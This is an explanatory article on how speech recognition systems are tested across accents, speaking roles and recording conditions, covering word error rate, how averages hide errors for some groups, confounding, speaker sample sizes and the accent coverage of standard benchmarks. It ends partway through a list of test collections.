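# Accents, speaking roles and recording conditions in tests of speech recognition

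## How speech recognition is scored and what differs between recordings

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into written text. It is used to caption videos, take dictation and transcribe meetings and phone calls. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) lists healthcare, probation and policing among the fields that now use it. Developers compare systems by running them on the same recordings and counting the wrong words. The count depends on the system, the speaker, their role in the conversation, the microphone and the room. Most of the widely used test recordings contain standard American English, read aloud or professionally recorded. A low error rate on those recordings gives little idea of how well a system will transcribe a Nigerian lecturer in an echoing hall or a Scottish patient on the phone.

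### From sound to words

Older speech recognition systems had three separate parts. An acoustic model matched stretches of audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model matched those sounds to written characters, and a language model estimated which words and longer sequences the characters were likely to form. Current systems combine all three in one neural network, which learns from very large collections of audio paired with transcripts. Typically, an encoder turns the audio into numbers that summarise the sound, and a decoder turns those numbers into text. In several of the most accurate systems compared in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the decoder is a large language model that developers trained on large amounts of text before connecting it to audio.

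The output therefore reflects both how well a word fits the sound and how probable the word is given its neighbours. The two usually agree when the pronunciation is familiar, but when it is unfamiliar the sound fits no word well, and a likelier word that sounds similar can replace the correct one. Harrington and colleagues give many examples from CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper system, which they ran on conversations with thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. In one example, "You support Leicester" became "You sport less time", although the system transcribed the city's name correctly 8 times out of 13. More than two-thirds of its substitutions shared at least some sounds with what the speaker had said.

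Rare words also cause errors. Systems assemble words from smaller pieces, so they can in principle spell a word that never occurred in their training data, but they tend to get such words wrong. *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) attributes this partly to the lack of an adequate model of the contexts in which the word occurs.

Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026), in *CARB*, tested how context affects speech recognition. Their speakers read out answers to short prompts, some of them deliberately wrong. For example, a speaker asked what a group classification is called says "spices" instead of "species". When the researchers played the question to the systems before the answer, overall error rates fell. But the systems also replaced deliberate mistakes with the expected word more often, which is helpful in dictation but a serious fault in a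 program meant to check a child's reading.

### Word error rate

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the system's output with a reference transcript, which is a human transcript of the same recording (and itself open to dispute), and counts three kinds of difference. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Then

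WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the three counts and N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

Suppose the reference transcript is "she did not take the blue tablets after lunch yesterday", which is ten words, and the system writes "she did take the blue tables after her lunch yesterday". The system substituted "tables" for "tablets", deleted "not" and inserted "her". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Each error adds ten percentage points, even though deleting "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence and inserting "her" barely changes it.

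WER is not a percentage of words wrong in the ordinary sense, because it can pass 100%. N counts only the words in the reference, while nothing limits the number of insertions. CrisperWhisper transcribed "summer's" as "some of us", which a conventional count treats as one substitution and two insertions. On a recording of that single word, the WER would be 300%. (Harrington and colleagues chose to count such cases as one error, so their overall figure of about 10% is not strictly comparable with a published WER.)

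Before scoring, researchers usually normalise both texts to remove differences that have nothing to do with recognition. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of systems, strips punctuation and capital letters, turns "zero" into "0", standardises spelling and drops fillers such as "um". Without this step, a system that writes "colour" would lose marks against a reference that has "color". In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) added their own rules to the leaderboard's, and WER dropped by about one percentage point for every system, which is as large as many of the differences between competing systems. Even after normalisation, writing "they were" when the speaker said "they was" counts as an error, although the meaning is the same.

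### Accent and variety

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation that a group of speakers shares. A dialect also has its own words and grammar, and "variety" is a neutral term for both. Del Rio et al. note that people in speech recognition sometimes use "accent" and "dialect" interchangeably. Every speaker has an accent, and newsreaders' English is as much an accent as Glaswegian. But in everyday talk people use the word for how others speak, and some research papers still refer to "unaccented" speech. Markl and Lai (2023) reject that phrase in *Everyone has an accent* for this reason.

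Accent and variety can cause different errors. Differences in pronunciation change the sound of a word the system was trained on. Harrington and colleagues cite earlier work on Newcastle English that traced most errors to pronunciation, such as vowel quality. Their own study includes an error that seems to come from grammar. A speaker said "I were like- just messing about", and the system wrote "I don't like just messing about". "Were" does not sound like "don't", so the system probably made this error because "I were" is rare in the text it was trained on.

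Speakers also differ in whether English is their first language (L1 speakers) or one they learned after another (L2 speakers). L2 speakers share a few tendencies, such as slower speech, but their first languages shape their English in quite different ways, so "foreign accent" is a poor description of any one of them.

### Speaking role

People also speak differently according to their role in a recording, such as lecturer, host, guest, doctor or patient. The sharpest contrast is between read speech, in which people say a given text aloud, and spontaneous speech, in which they choose their own words, with or without a set topic. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) notes that people tend to read in a tenser, more formal manner and to control their articulation. Reading can also mask an accent (Sanabria, Bogoychev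 and colleagues, 2023, *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*). A test with many accents may therefore understate the difficulty they cause for speech recognition if everyone in it is reading.

Spontaneous speech contains false starts, repetitions, hesitations, and small words reduced to a single vowel. Harrington and colleagues report that, on the leaderboard's recordings, the best system makes errors on about 2% of words in read speech and 5–12% in spontaneous speech. The read and spontaneous recordings also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spontaneity.

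Prepared speech lies between the two, since it is planned but not scripted. The leaderboard's term for this style is "oratory", which covers TED talks and speeches in the European Parliament.

The length of a turn also affects WER. The eight systems that Al-Ali and colleagues tested had WERs of 34% to 68% on single-word answers and 7% to 24% on whole sentences. A single word gives the system no surrounding words to use as context, so a person whose role consists of brief replies is at a disadvantage regardless of accent.

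The same person can have different speaking roles. Markl and Lai list the task, the formality, the topic, the relationship to the listener and the listener's accent among the things that alter someone's speech. A recording of a doctor giving a lecture is therefore rather different test material from a recording of the same doctor seeing patients.

### Recording condition and setting

The recording condition is everything that affects the voice on its way to the file, including the microphone, its distance from the mouth, the channel, the room and any other sound. A more distant microphone picks up more echo and background sound relative to the voice. The channel is the route the signal takes. A traditional phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies, so it loses detail that a video call keeps. Whether each speaker has a separate track also matters. Beck and colleagues recorded their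 callers on separate tracks. Sanabria and colleagues used the video-call program Zoom and got both voices on one track, so overlapping talk is mixed together.

Some kinds of background noise make speech much harder to recognize than others. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 systems on clips from online video. The ten best had error rates of roughly 3–4% with music behind the voice, but 12% to nearly 20% with crowd chatter, traffic and similar noise. The paper suggests that chatter accounts for the higher error rates because it is itself speech.

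Each setting, meaning the kind of occasion recorded, tends to come with particular speaking roles and recording conditions. The typical combinations are roughly as follows, though each has many exceptions.

| Setting | How prepared | Turns | Usual recording condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Planned, seldom read word for word; questions improvised | Very long | Lapel or lectern microphone, or a distant camera in an echoing room |
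| Podcast | Host's introduction often scripted, conversation improvised | Medium, with some overlap | Close microphones, or a guest on a call |
| Vlog (video diary) | From loose outline to full script | Long, usually one speaker | Phone or camera microphone, street noise, added music |
| Phone or video call | Improvised | Short | Consumer device, compressed channel |
| Medical consultation | Improvised around routine questions | Short, the patient's often a word or two | One device at unequal distances from the speakers |

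Accent, speaking style and background noise vary together between recordings, so a higher error rate on vlogs than on lectures could be due to street noise, looser speech or a different mix of accents. To separate these effects, a test needs enough recordings of each combination of accent, role and setting.

### How researchers label accents

An accent gap is the difference in WER between two groups of speakers, so measuring one requires deciding who belongs to which group. Papers rarely explain how they make that decision. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, read 22 papers from 2022 on accent and speech recognition, and none defined "accent". Ten sorted speakers by region or nationality, eight into native and non-native, four by first language and two by race. Some papers used more than one scheme, and two used none.

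Speakers can label their own accents. Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, lets contributors describe their accent in free text, and Mozilla defines accent for them as "the way you pronounce words". In *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, Reid and Williams (2023) found only 14,822 accent entries in 861,134 speaker rows and reduced them to 164 distinct accents. About two-thirds of the descriptors were geographic, but others described an accent's strength or social register, as in "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (RP, Received Pronunciation, is the upper-class British accent). Self-description draws on what speakers know about their own accents, but the entries are hard to compare. Some of Sanabria and colleagues' participants gave answers as vague as "fluent", so a linguist had to label their accents from their life histories. Beck and colleagues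 instead had speakers choose one of fourteen categories and had reviewers check sample recordings.

Country is the easiest accent label to obtain and probably the crudest. One widely used collection of earnings calls labels speakers by the company's country, but Beck and colleagues object that a speaker may come from somewhere else. Even an accurate nationality leaves out a lot, including the speaker's native language. Most of the South African speakers in Beck and colleagues' recordings have Zulu as their main native language, so the result for "South African English" applies poorly to someone who grew up speaking Afrikaans.

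A speaker's first language helps explain many of their pronunciations, but it doesn't show when, where and how they learned English, or how much they use it. Sanabria and colleagues collected this information but chose not to compare their groups of second-language (L2) speakers because the speakers within each group varied too much.

Listeners' ratings are based on the sound itself, but they also depend on the listener. Al-Ali and colleagues had three English tutors, from Canada, the United States and Britain, rate each speaker as native or as having a light, medium or heavy accent. Agreement between pairs of tutors was 0.40, 0.47 and 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is too low to treat one tutor's rating of "heavy" as a fact about the speaker. Familiarity with an accent changes how strong it seems, and Markl and Lai add that a strong accent is not necessarily hard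 to understand.

Researchers also merge accents into broad groups. A common scheme, from the linguist Braj Kachru, sorts countries into three circles: the Inner Circle, where most people speak English natively; the Outer Circle, where English is an established second language, as in India and Nigeria; and the Expanding Circle, where people learn it as a foreign language. Ayllon and colleagues grouped the same clips by Kachru's circles, by native and non-native, and by standard American against everything else. The native/non-native split gave gaps of 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the system. The standard American split gave smaller gaps because "everything else" mixes other native accents, which the systems transcribe well, with non-native ones. The size of an accent gap therefore depends partly on how the accents are grouped. Kachru's circles can also hide differences within a group,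 because they sort countries rather than voices. General American and Scottish speakers both fall in the Inner Circle, yet the systems that Beck and colleagues tested made on average twice as many errors on the Scottish recordings.

### Robustness and average accuracy

A speech recognition system is robust if its accuracy holds when the accent, the speaking role or the recording condition changes. Average accuracy doesn't measure this. The Open ASR Leaderboard, for example, ranks systems by their mean WER over several datasets, which doesn't show how much a system's WER varies from one dataset to another. Groups with few recordings also have little effect on a mean. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system whose developers reported results over all languages in Common Voice. Speakers of less common English accents make up so little of that collection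 that the system could transcribe their speech badly without noticeably changing the average.

Beck and colleagues argue that better average accuracy does not guarantee robustness, and they compare two Nvidia systems, Parakeet v3 and Canary-1B. Parakeet has the lower average WER over their fourteen accents, 9.2% against 11.2%. Its error rate on the worst accent is 2.5 times that on the best, against 2.3 times for Canary, which makes Parakeet look less robust. But the difference between its best and worst accents is smaller, 7.7 percentage points against 8.3, which makes it look more robust. Both calculations are valid, since the ratio shows how unevenly the errors fall and the difference shows how many more wrong words per hundred the worst-served speakers get. A system that did equally badly for everybody would look robust on either measure, so a gap means little without the error rates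 on both sides of it.

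## How an average score can hide the errors of one group

Suppose a test set contains 9,500 words from speakers in group A and 500 from speakers in group B. A speech recognition system has a WER of 5% on group A (475 errors) and 25% on group B (125 errors). Its overall WER is 6.0%, or 600 errors in 10,000 words.

The developer then releases an update that lowers A's WER to 4% (380 errors) and raises B's to 35% (175 errors). The overall WER falls to 5.55%, so the update would count as progress on a leaderboard, even though the system now makes about one error for every three words that group B says.

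### Averages, worst groups and gaps

The overall WER is an average of the group WERs, weighted by each group's share of the words:

overall WER = (0.95 × A's WER) + (0.05 × B's WER)

With these weights, a one-point improvement for A cancels out a 19-point decline for B. B's WER could have risen to 44% before the overall WER returned to 6.0%.

The weights depend on whose speech the test's makers collected, which may have little to do with who will use the system. *Accented Speech Recognition* (Aksënova, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes weighting each group's WER by the number of people in the group instead. If B made up 30% of the population, the update would raise this average from 11.0% to 13.3%. The update makes the average worse for any population in which B's share is more than one in eleven.

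Other summaries avoid choosing weights or use only some of the groups. The macro-average counts every group equally, the worst-group score is the highest WER of any group, and the gap is either the difference or the ratio between groups' WERs.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Word-weighted average | 6.0% | 5.55% |
| Macro-average | 15.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst-group WER | 25% | 35% |
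| Absolute gap (B minus A) | 20 points | 31 points |
| Relative gap (B divided by A) | 5.0 | 8.75 |

Here only the word-weighted average improves. The macro-average reflects the loss in one group partly because there are only two groups. With fourteen groups, a one-point improvement in each of thirteen would cancel out a 13-point loss in the other.

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) found a case in which the average improved while the worst-served group did worse. They took a system that combined Whisper's largest encoder with a language model and pruned the encoder, removing its layers two at a time to reduce the computation it needed. After each removal, they retrained the component connecting the encoder to the language model and tested the system on Fair-Speech, a collection of spoken commands for a smart speaker. Removing the first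 two layers lowered the overall word error rate (WER) from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the WER for Black speakers, already the highest of seven ethnic groups, from 27.2% to 28.1%.

Black speakers supplied almost 30% of those recordings, so an average can hide the errors of a group that isn't small. This can happen when other groups improve by more, as Native American speakers did (from 21.5% to 19.0%). The effect occurred only with the largest encoder. With the two smaller ones, the first cut also raised the overall WER, so the damage would have been visible in the average. A method designed to reduce unfairness can have a similar side effect. *InterCorrect* (2026) reports that one version of its correction improved average performance but widened gaps by age and socioeconomic background.

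Differences and ratios again gave conflicting results, as they did for Nvidia's Parakeet and Canary. After Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers, the WER rose from 27.2% to 51.0% for Black speakers and from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers. The difference grew from 13.5 points to 24.5, while the ratio fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92. When they instead fine-tuned the original system, every group's WER fell but the ratio rose to 2.20. Judged on the ratio alone, fine-tuning looks worse than removing the layers, which raised every group's WER by more than half.

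A gap can also narrow because the better-served group does worse. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compares several measures of bias on Dutch recordings. When people read aloud, one system had a WER of 21.5% for Dutch teenagers and 57.2% for non-native adults. When they talked to a machine, the figures were 38.6% and 59.4%. Both groups did worse, but the difference between them fell from 35.7 points to 20.8, and the ratio fell too. Measures that use every group, such as the average distance of the groups from their mean, also count the groups in the middle, but they have the same weakness. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) lists several of these measures.

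Averages can also mislead a developer choosing between two systems. *ASR4REAL* (Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve, 2021) calculated a WER for each speaker, then reported the median, the WER that the worst tenth of speakers exceeded, and the results for the best and worst accents. On one set of read recordings, a small wav2vec 2.0 system had a lower median than a SpeechBrain system (9.5% against 10.4%; both systems are now old). But on their worst accents, the wav2vec 2.0 system had a WER of 23.8% and the SpeechBrain system 20.8%. The worst tenth of speakers had WERs above 25.5% with wav2vec 2.0 and above 21.9% with SpeechBrain.

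### When a difference in setting looks like a difference in accent

Separate scores for each accent can mislead too, if speakers with different accents appear in different settings. Suppose a system has a WER of 5% on lectures and 15% on vlogs, whoever is speaking. In the test set, 80% of accent A's words come from lectures and 80% of accent B's come from vlogs:

A: (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 15%) = 7%

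B: (0.2 × 5%) + (0.8 × 15%) = 13%

The test reports an accent gap of 6 points, though accent has no effect at all.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose B's WER really is 6 points higher in every setting, so 11% on lectures and 21% on vlogs, but the test contains only lectures from B's speakers. A's words are 40% lectures and 60% vlogs:

A: (0.4 × 5%) + (0.6 × 15%) = 11%

B: 1.0 × 11% = 11%

The test now shows no gap. This is probably the more harmful mistake, because a 6-point gap at least prompts somebody to look for the cause.

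Statisticians call this confounding, and setting is only one possible source of it. Aksënova and colleagues point out that recording quality and background noise can vary with region. A speaker's other characteristics can also be confounded with accent or with each other, as happened in the Fair-Speech collection. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced the collection, reported a WER for men about twice that for women. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, noted that the men in Fair-Speech were much more likely than the women to be Black. They ran three other systems on the same recordings and compared men and women who were alike in ethnicity, age, first language and socioeconomic background. The overall gender gap disappeared. So did an odd result in which people aged 31 to 45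 had more errors than every other age group.

The raw figures for first language were also surprising, because native English speakers did slightly worse than average and several groups of L2 speakers did better. When Herron and colleagues separated the native speakers by ethnicity, only Black native speakers had clearly higher error rates, and this was true of all three systems. A simple comparison of L1 and L2 speakers would not have shown this. But these finer comparisons have fewer speakers in each group, so the analysis can't rule out a small gender or age effect.

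### Crossed designs, matching and regression

The cleanest remedy is a crossed design, in which every accent appears in every setting. Researchers can then compare accents within each setting and average the settings with the same weights for every accent. In the first example above, equal weights give both accents a WER of 10%. In the second, they would give A 10% and B 16%, but B's score can't be calculated from that test because it has no vlogs from B's speakers. A test needs some recordings for every combination of accent and setting, but the amounts can differ because reweighting can correct an uneven mix.

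Researchers who have to use existing recordings often use matching, which means selecting recordings so that the groups are similar in setting, age, gender or whatever else is known about the speakers. Matching needs no assumption about how setting affects errors, but *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) objects that it discards informative recordings and that a good match may not exist. In the second example, matching on setting would discard all of A's vlogs. It would correctly find a gap of 6 points on lectures but leave nothing to compare on vlogs.

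Liu and colleagues propose regression instead, which keeps all the recordings and estimates the effects of accent, setting and speaker together. Applied to accent and setting, their model is

log(expected errors) = log(words) + accent effect + setting effect + speaker effect

Subtracting log(words) from both sides leaves the logarithm of the WER on the left. The model estimates one number, called a fixed effect, for each accent and each setting. The speaker effect is a random effect because the model treats the speakers as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much speakers in that population vary. A model with both kinds of effect is called a mixed-effects model. This one treats the number of errors as a Poisson variable, a standard choice for counts. A model of the proportion of words wrong would fail whenever there were more errors than words.

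To test the method, Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with no true difference in WER and added a nuisance factor that raised errors by about 11%. When the factor affected 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's, a simple comparison of WERs gave a statistically significant difference in 83% of runs. The regression that included the factor gave one in 5% of runs, the rate expected by chance.

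The regression can adjust only for factors that have been recorded and included in the model. Adding a speaker effect does not adjust for factors left out. The Fair-Speech paper fitted this kind of model with a speaker effect but only one characteristic at a time, so its comparison of men and women still reflected differences in ethnic makeup between the two groups.

The logarithm also matters, because effects that add on a log scale multiply on the ordinary scale. In the second example, B's WER is 6 points higher than A's in both settings, which makes it 2.2 times A's on lectures but 1.4 times A's on vlogs. If the test has no vlogs from B's speakers, the regression will apply the lecture ratio to vlogs and predict a WER of 33% for B, when the true figure is 21%. Researchers can let the accent effect differ between settings if they have recordings in all four cells, but if one cell is empty,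 its estimated WER depends on the model they choose.

Adjusting for a difference is also sometimes wrong. If speakers of one variety use words or grammar that the system handles badly, those errors are part of what the speakers experience. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend controlling for the text when studying voices alone, and letting it vary when studying how well a system serves people in practice.

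### An example of matching from 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on matched interview clips from 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems had a large gap. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had WERs of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The WER was above 50% for 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers. Companies update such systems continually, so these figures describe the products of that time.

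The interviews came from two existing collections. The Black speakers lived in Princeville (North Carolina), Rochester (New York) and Washington, DC, and the white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then chose 2,141 clips from each collection so that the two sets had similar distributions of age, gender and clip length. To match the sets, they dropped about half of their clips and nine of their 51 white speakers.

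Matching made age, gender and clip length unlikely explanations for the gap. Everybody also had the same speaking role, as an interviewee. But people choose their own words in an interview, so the systems might have struggled with what the Black speakers said rather than how they said it. To check, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both used. With most of the systems, the WERs on these phrases were again about twice as high for Black speakers, for example 13% against 7% with Microsoft's and 28% against 12% with Apple's. Vocabulary and grammar can't explain a gap on identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to pronunciation and prosody (rhythm, pitch and stress).

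Recordings of the same words can still differ in other ways. The two groups came from different parts of the country, and the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette in 2004, while the others were digital and more recent. Princeville had the highest median WER, at 38%, but Washington's was 31% with digital recordings. The cassettes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the study can't show how much they contributed.

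The strongest evidence that dialect contributes to the errors comes from Rochester, where the median WER was only 20%, close to Sacramento's 18%. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 clips and found the fewest per word in Rochester, more in Washington and the most in Princeville. The error rates rose in the same order. The researchers caution that they had too few speakers at each site to know whether the places differ in general. Still, the Rochester result suggests that a speaker's race is a poor substitute for a description of their speech.

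Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, later removed several of these differences. Their speakers all came from Washington State, were recorded under the same conditions and said words from the same list, each in the frame "write ... today". They tested four commercial systems in 2022, and the average WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. A gap remained, then, when region, equipment and words were the same. It was smaller than in 2020, but that doesn't show that region and equipment caused most of the earlier gap, because the systems were different and people may use fewer dialect features when saying listed words than in an interview. The comparison also included only four speakers per group, and IBM's system had the same WER, 21%, for both groups.

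### Why the number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings

Four speakers is a very small sample, even if each of them says a lot. If a system misrecognizes someone's vowels in one sentence, it will probably do the same in the next, so 500 sentences from ten people contain much less information about an accent than 500 sentences from 500 people.

If the individual WERs of ten speakers have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the standard error of their mean is 6 / √10, or about 1.9 points. Multiplying this by 2.26, the t-distribution value for ten observations, gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4.3 points. A mean WER of 12% is then compatible with anything from about 8% to 16% for the accent as a whole. The interval for the difference between two such groups is wider, at plus or minus 5.6 points, so a measured gap of 5 points could easily be due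 to the choice of speakers. These calculations assume that the speakers are a random sample of people with the accent, which volunteers rarely are.

Longer recordings help only up to a point. They give a more exact WER for each of the ten people, but they do nothing about the differences between people. Herron and colleagues make this argument and give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

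n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between speakers and δ is the gap to be detected. z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks of a false alarm and of a missed gap that the researcher accepts. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a gap of 10 points, the formula gives Herron and colleagues' figure of about 35 speakers per group. (They describe a one-sided test, which would need only about 28.) With a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes 23 speakers per group, and a 2-point gap about 140.

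Researchers who treat utterances as independent can find gaps between groups where none exist. Liu, Veliche and Peng simulated two groups with equal WERs, each with 100 speakers and 50 utterances per speaker. When speakers varied a lot, the usual method produced a significant difference in 43% of runs, against 5% for the regression with speaker effects. They saw the same problem in LibriSpeech, a widely used set of audiobook readings. When they treated utterances as independent, men had significantly fewer errors than women in one part of the test set and significantly more in the other. Those parts contain only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither difference was significant when the model included speaker effects.

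A simpler correction is to resample speakers. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the test data and recalculating the result each time. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, drew whole blocks instead of single utterances, where a block was one conversation or one speaker's part in a meeting. When they compared two systems on meeting recordings, this roughly doubled the width of the 95% interval for the improvement, from 1.67–1.94 points to 1.51–2.09. The improvement was statistically significant either way, but a smaller one might not have been with the wider interval.

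The same correction applies to the studies above. Kolluri and colleagues resampled utterances, so their 0.9-point rise for Black speakers is less certain than its p-value of .009 implies. Koenecke and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.4 points, roughly what they would get by treating every clip as independent, but their 16-point gap is large enough that this matters little. Even if speakers' WERs had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap's margin of error with samples of 73 and 42 people would be about 6 points.

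Worst-group scores are especially sensitive to small samples. If a system recognizes fourteen accents equally well, and a test includes ten speakers of each, with a standard deviation of 6 points among speakers of the same accent, the best and worst accents will still differ by about 6.5 points on average by chance. Metzger and colleagues measure the gap to the accent with the highest WER, which is a sensible way to look for failures, but that gap needs to be compared with the one expected by chance.

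A group's score also depends on how much each speaker counts. Suppose nine speakers have a WER of 10% and say 500 words each, while a tenth has a WER of 40% and says 4,500 words. The group's word-weighted WER is 25%, but the average over speakers is 13%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging over speakers, so that one talkative person doesn't dominate the accent's score. They also remove speakers whose WER is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Removing them gives a steadier estimate for a typical speaker, but it is risky in a test of robustness, because the people a system fails almost completely may be the ones the test most needs to find.

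### How many combinations a test can cover

Testing every combination of 14 accents, six settings and two roles requires 14 × 6 × 2 = 168 cells. Ten speakers per cell would take 1,680 people and still leave a margin of error of about 4 points either way in each cell's WER. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap between any two cells would take 23 speakers per cell, or 3,864 in all, compared with the 593 in Fair-Speech.

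A test can leave out some cells without loss. Most vlogs have only one speaker, so the test can omit the second role in vlogs, which removes fourteen cells. The intended use may rule out many more. A company that sells software for medical consultations needs doctors and patients with all fourteen accents, but it doesn't need podcasts. That leaves 28 cells, which require 644 people at 23 speakers per cell.

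A test can also have fewer speakers per cell if its purpose is to compare accents overall. With ten people in each of an accent's twelve cells, every accent has 120 speakers, and the margin on its average WER is only about 1.1 points. Two people per cell would still give 24 speakers per accent, or 336 in total, and a margin of about 2.5 points. This smaller test works well for finding out whether a system is worse for Nigerian speakers in general. It gives almost no reliable information about a single cell, such as Nigerian guests on podcasts, so results for single cells shouldn't be used to judge how well the system works for those groups.

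Another option is to record each accent in only three of the six settings, chosen so that different accents share some settings. This halves the number of cells to 84, and regression can still separate the effect of accent from that of setting. But it assumes that the accent gap is similar in the settings left out, which can be badly wrong. In the Dutch figures, the gap between teenagers and non-native adults was 15 points smaller when they talked to a machine than when they read aloud. The cells to keep are therefore those where an error would do the most harm or where there is reason to expect an unusual gap. A patient's short answers in a consultation meet both criteria.

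Merging accents reduces the number of speakers a test needs, and Herron and colleagues accept an "other" category when groups are too small to analyse separately. The merged group's score is more precise, but its speakers may have little in common. It is usually better to record in fewer conditions, because a researcher can easily, if imperfectly, imitate a phone line or add street noise to a clean recording, whereas giving a speaker a different accent is much harder.

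Finally, one person can fill several cells. A doctor might give a lecture, appear on a podcast and see a patient. This means fewer people need to be recruited, and settings can be compared using the same speaker. Recordings of the same person are not independent, so the analysis needs to include a speaker effect, and ten doctors recorded in three settings still count as only ten speakers of their accent.

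## What the standard benchmarks cover and whether accent gaps have shrunk

Most published error rates come from test sets whose makers mostly gathered speech that was plentiful and free to share, such as audiobooks and parliamentary debates, and took whatever accents came with it. They did not design the sets to systematically cover combinations of accent, speaking role and recording setting. Eight sets appear often in developers' reports.

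| Set | Setting | Speech | Accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | Read | Largely US, no labels |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | Planned | Largely US, no labels |
| AMI | Meetings | Spontaneous | Mostly non-native |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | Read and spontaneous | No labels |
| Earnings-22 | Companies' earnings calls | Planned and spontaneous | International, labelled by the company's country |
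| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | Planned | European, with a separate 29 hours of non-native English |
| Common Voice | Volunteers recording themselves | Read | Many, but US by far the most common |
| FLEURS | Sentences from Wikipedia | Read | Mainstream US in the English part |

Srivastav and colleagues list the sources and speaking styles of most of these sets, and much of the information about accents comes from Metzger and colleagues. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which introduces a test of African-accented English, describes the sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard as dominated by North American and British English. That description fits LibriSpeech, but it fits AMI less well, since AMI's makers describe the participants as mostly non-native speakers. The bigger problem is that most accents appear in only one or two settings. Metzger and colleagues note that developers test mainstream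 US English in phone conversations, talks and audiobooks, but in several reports they test other accents only on the read sentences of Common Voice.

As of March 2026, the leaderboard's main English ranking averages eight scores with equal weight. Two come from LibriSpeech, whose cleaner and noisier halves count separately, and two more come from financial meetings and earnings calls. Half of the average therefore measures how well a system transcribes people reading books aloud or discussing company results. Common Voice is not among the eight, and the leaderboard uses FLEURS only for languages other than English. A separate ranking for long recordings includes CORAAL, which has 159 hours of interviews with African American speakers.

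Metzger and colleagues argue that the makers of these sets wanted diversity but measured it in hours or languages. The papers that introduced LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM describe them first by size (1,000 hours and 774 talks), in keeping with the slogan "there is no data like more data", attributed to Robert Mercer, then at IBM. FLEURS covers many languages, but its makers recruited "native" speakers for each, which leaves little room for variation within a language. A set with a hundred languages can easily have a narrower range of English accents than an English-only set.

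### How often developers test on varied accents

To find out how much attention developers pay to accents, Metzger and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten families of speech recognition systems, which Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, Nvidia and Google released between 2021 and 2025. They listed every test set used in each report to measure accuracy in English, counting the parts of composite benchmarks separately. They counted each report's use of a set as one evaluation, for a total of 61. Only 12 of these used a set whose makers had explicitly considered a range of accents.

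Four of the twelve evaluations come from Whisper's report. Microsoft's WavLM and three Meta systems (MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual) have none. The paper's text names only three systems with none, but its table also shows zero for SeamlessM4T.

The count leaves out CORAAL, which OpenAI used for Whisper, and Casual Conversations, a fairness-testing set that Nvidia used for Canary-Qwen. Including both would raise the total to 14 of 61, or 23% instead of 20%.

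In another respect, the count is generous because it includes any set with varied accents, even if the developer didn't report results for each accent. AMI accounts for three of the twelve evaluations and the English part of Common Voice for another three. Developers usually publish a single WER for each of these sets, so readers can't see the gap between accents. Probably well under twelve of the evaluations could have exposed a gap.

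### Sixteen systems on the same recordings

Metzger and colleagues then ran 16 systems from these families on recordings that none of the developers had used for testing. They began with 39 collections and rejected those without accent labels, without native speakers for comparison or with too much noise. Some owners had not yet granted access. Four collections remained:

- In the Speech Accent Archive, speakers with twelve first languages, including English, read the same short passage about a shopping trip.
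- L2-Arctic has 24 speakers, four for each of six first languages, who read sentences from old books. Most of them also describe a picture story about a suitcase in their own words.
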